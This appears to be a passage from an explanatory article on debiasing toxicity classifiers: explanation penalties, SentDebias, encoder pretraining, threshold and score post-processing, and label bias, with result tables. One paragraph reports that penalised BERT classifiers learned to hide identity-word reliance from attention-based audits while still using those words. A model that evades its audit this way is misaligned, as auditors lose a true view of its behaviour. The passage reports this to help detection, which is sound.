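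These penalties consistently reduced the disparity in missed toxic comments for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. The researchers report the same pattern for RoBERTa and for the Jigsaw data. The best penalty depended somewhat on the encoder. Attention-based penalties did especially well on BERT, while a penalty based on the product of word vectors and their gradients gave a good balance across all the models. Combining explanation penalties with the older methods worked better than either alone.

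The gains are somewhat less impressive than they look because the team selected a separate classifier for each fairness measure. A platform can deploy only one classifier, and the one with the smallest gap between groups in missed toxic comments may not have the best swap score.

In one study, neither explanations nor group gaps on the validation set predicted better than chance which of several BERT and RoBERTa classifiers would have the smallest group gaps on the test set. The validation sets had only 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion. These are too few to measure an error gap precisely, so a developer who uses them to compare remedies is choosing mostly at random.

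An explanation penalty may also teach the classifier to make the identity word look unimportant without ignoring it. In Wang and colleagues' penalised BERT classifiers, attention weights became much worse at revealing biased predictions, especially after training with an attention penalty. Removing the word and observing the change in the output still revealed them. An auditor should therefore use a different explanation method from the one used in training, or swap the identity words.

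### Debiasing the encoder before fine-tuning

If pretraining caused most of a gap, cleaning up the encoder once would help everyone who fine-tunes it later. SentDebias, the method that Elsafoury and colleagues tested, looks for directions in the encoder's vector space that correspond to a group attribute. It takes sentences that contain identity words, such as "woman" and "man", collects their vectors and finds the main directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ in which they vary. It then removes those directions from each sentence vector $h$:

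$$h' = h - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (h \cdot v_k)\, v_k.$$

Removing bias directions lowered most CrowS-Pairs scores, but lower isn't always better because 0.5 is neutral. Removing racial directions changed the race scores from 0.513 to 0.440 for ALBERT, from 0.581 to 0.398 for BERT and from 0.527 to 0.467 for RoBERTa. All three encoders ended up further from neutral than they began, on the opposite side. The SEAT scores were identical to three decimals before and after, which is suspicious because the method is supposed to change sentence vectors.

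Fine-tuning the altered encoders changed AUC by only about 0.01 in either direction. Of the nine combinations of encoder and attribute, only RoBERTa on religion improved on all three fairness measures, with its true positive gap falling from 0.160 to 0.100. BERT's gap for religion grew from 0.063 to 0.084. Removing the same directions after fine-tuning brought the gaps close to zero, but it also reduced the classifiers to roughly chance performance, with AUC between 0.42 and 0.56.

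Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate speech dataset with the word-importance penalty, threw away the classification head, and fine-tuned the encoder again on another dataset without any penalty. Whoever does the second step needs no identity labels or special loss. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a control trained without the penalty in the first step.

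| Training before the final dataset | Gab: F1 | Gab: template gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: template gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 20.0 | 53.7 | 11.5 |
| Other dataset, no penalty | 47.8 | 14.0 | 55.8 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset, with penalty | 49.9 | 12.2 | 56.4 | 6.9 |

The debiased encoder led to smaller template gaps without lowering F1, but a control trained on the same extra hate speech data without debiasing achieved about three quarters of the improvement on Gab and 70 percent on Stormfront. The remaining difference on Gab is 1.8 points, less than the 3.3 points by which repeated runs of the debiased version varied. When the two datasets were halves of the same collection, the debiasing penalty accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, so the benefit of debiasing seems to carry over best when the later data resemble the earlier data.

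The results for dialect were more encouraging. A classifier adversarially trained on the Founta tweets and then fine-tuned on the Davidson tweets flagged 18.8 percent of the tweets in African-American English. The rate was 21.2 percent without the Founta training and 21.0 percent when that training included no debiasing. Adversarial training directly on the Davidson tweets had not helped.

Reducing identity and dialect bias at the same time was unreliable. One encoder, trained on Stormfront and Founta to reduce both, had a template gap of 21.3 after fine-tuning on Gab, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Freezing the debiased encoder so that later training couldn't undo the effect did not reliably help either. The Stormfront classifier with a frozen encoder lost nine points of F1 and wrongly flagged 35 percent of harmless newspaper sentences, compared with 19 percent when the whole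 encoder was trained.

All these experiments started from RoBERTa-base, so they don't show whether the effect carries over to BERT or DeBERTa. Together with the SentDebias results, they suggest that a debiased encoder helps modestly and that the final fine-tuning dataset still largely determines the gap.

### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

The remedies that need the least computation leave the classifier unchanged and adjust how its output is used to flag text. Baldini and colleagues tried three, and each runs in minutes or less on a laptop.

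The first, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, uses only the flags. It randomly changes some decisions, with different probabilities for each group, until the error rates match. In the earlier worked example, encoder B's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.20 on comments about religion, and 0.78 and 0.04 on the others. The best pair of rates that random changes can give both sets is about 0.81 and 0.19. Reaching it requires flagging 16 percent of the comments not about religion that the classifier had passed, which raises the number of harmless ones wrongly flagged from 320 to about 1,530.

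A method that minimises total errors won't even produce the matched rates above, because flagging nothing also gives equal error rates and a perfect fairness score, with 1,200 errors instead of about 1,900. The method will flag comments only if the developer counts a missed toxic comment as at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrong flag.

Working with the scores instead of the flags is much less wasteful. If encoder B's scores follow the same bell curves as before, a higher threshold for comments about religion lowers the equalized odds gap from 0.16 to about 0.06 and raises the F1 of the toxic class from 0.72 to 0.73. Matching the false positive rates exactly would create a 23-point gap in true positive rates, so the best threshold leaves a small gap in both rates.

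The Fair Score Transformer, the second method that Baldini and colleagues tested, generalizes this idea. It changes the scores as little as possible while keeping the difference in average scores between groups, calculated separately for toxic and harmless comments, below a limit $\epsilon$. The developer then applies a threshold to the new scores. Because $\epsilon$ limits the difference in scores rather than in flags, lowering it doesn't always reduce the equalized odds gap, so the developer has to search over both $\epsilon$ and the threshold on development data. The third method only tunes the threshold.

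For a BERT classifier fine-tuned on Civil Comments, the Fair Score Transformer changed the equalized odds gaps as follows:

| Comments that mention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Any gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
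| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Baldini and colleagues fitted the method only to the three broad groups, but the fine groups mostly improved too. The important exception was LGBT people, whose gap did not change even though the gap for the broad group that includes their comments, gender and sexual orientation, halved. An audit of only the broad group would have missed this.

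On this dataset, the method could halve the gap for religion while accuracy fell by only about 2 percent. The other models showed similar trends. On HateXplain, the results depended on the encoder. The Fair Score Transformer reduced the gap for BERT on both the development and test sets, but for some other models the improvement on the development set disappeared on the test set. The random-change method narrowed the gaps of all the models, but balanced accuracy fell by more than six points in some cases. Tuning the threshold alone did not help any of the models.

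A correction of this kind applies to one trained classifier, and a new seed can change the gap considerably, so the developer has to refit the correction after every retraining. Applying any rule that treats groups differently also requires knowing which group a new comment mentions. The test data have human labels for this, but a live platform would need a keyword list or a second classifier, whose mistakes would weaken the correction.

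### Gaps that come from the labels

Annotators are another source of bias, which Elsafoury and colleagues left out because Civil Comments has no information about its annotators. Changing the encoder does not remove this bias, and neither does any remedy that treats the labels as correct. If annotators wrongly marked harmless tweets in African-American English as toxic, a method that equalises error rates will count flags on those tweets as correct and preserve them. Adding copies of comments with the group swapped will spread the wrong labels to comments about other groups. Before choosing a remedy, a developer should have people who know the dialect or community relabel a few hundred of the comments behind the gap. If many labels change, the developer should correct the training and test labels and measure the gap again before trying any other remedy.
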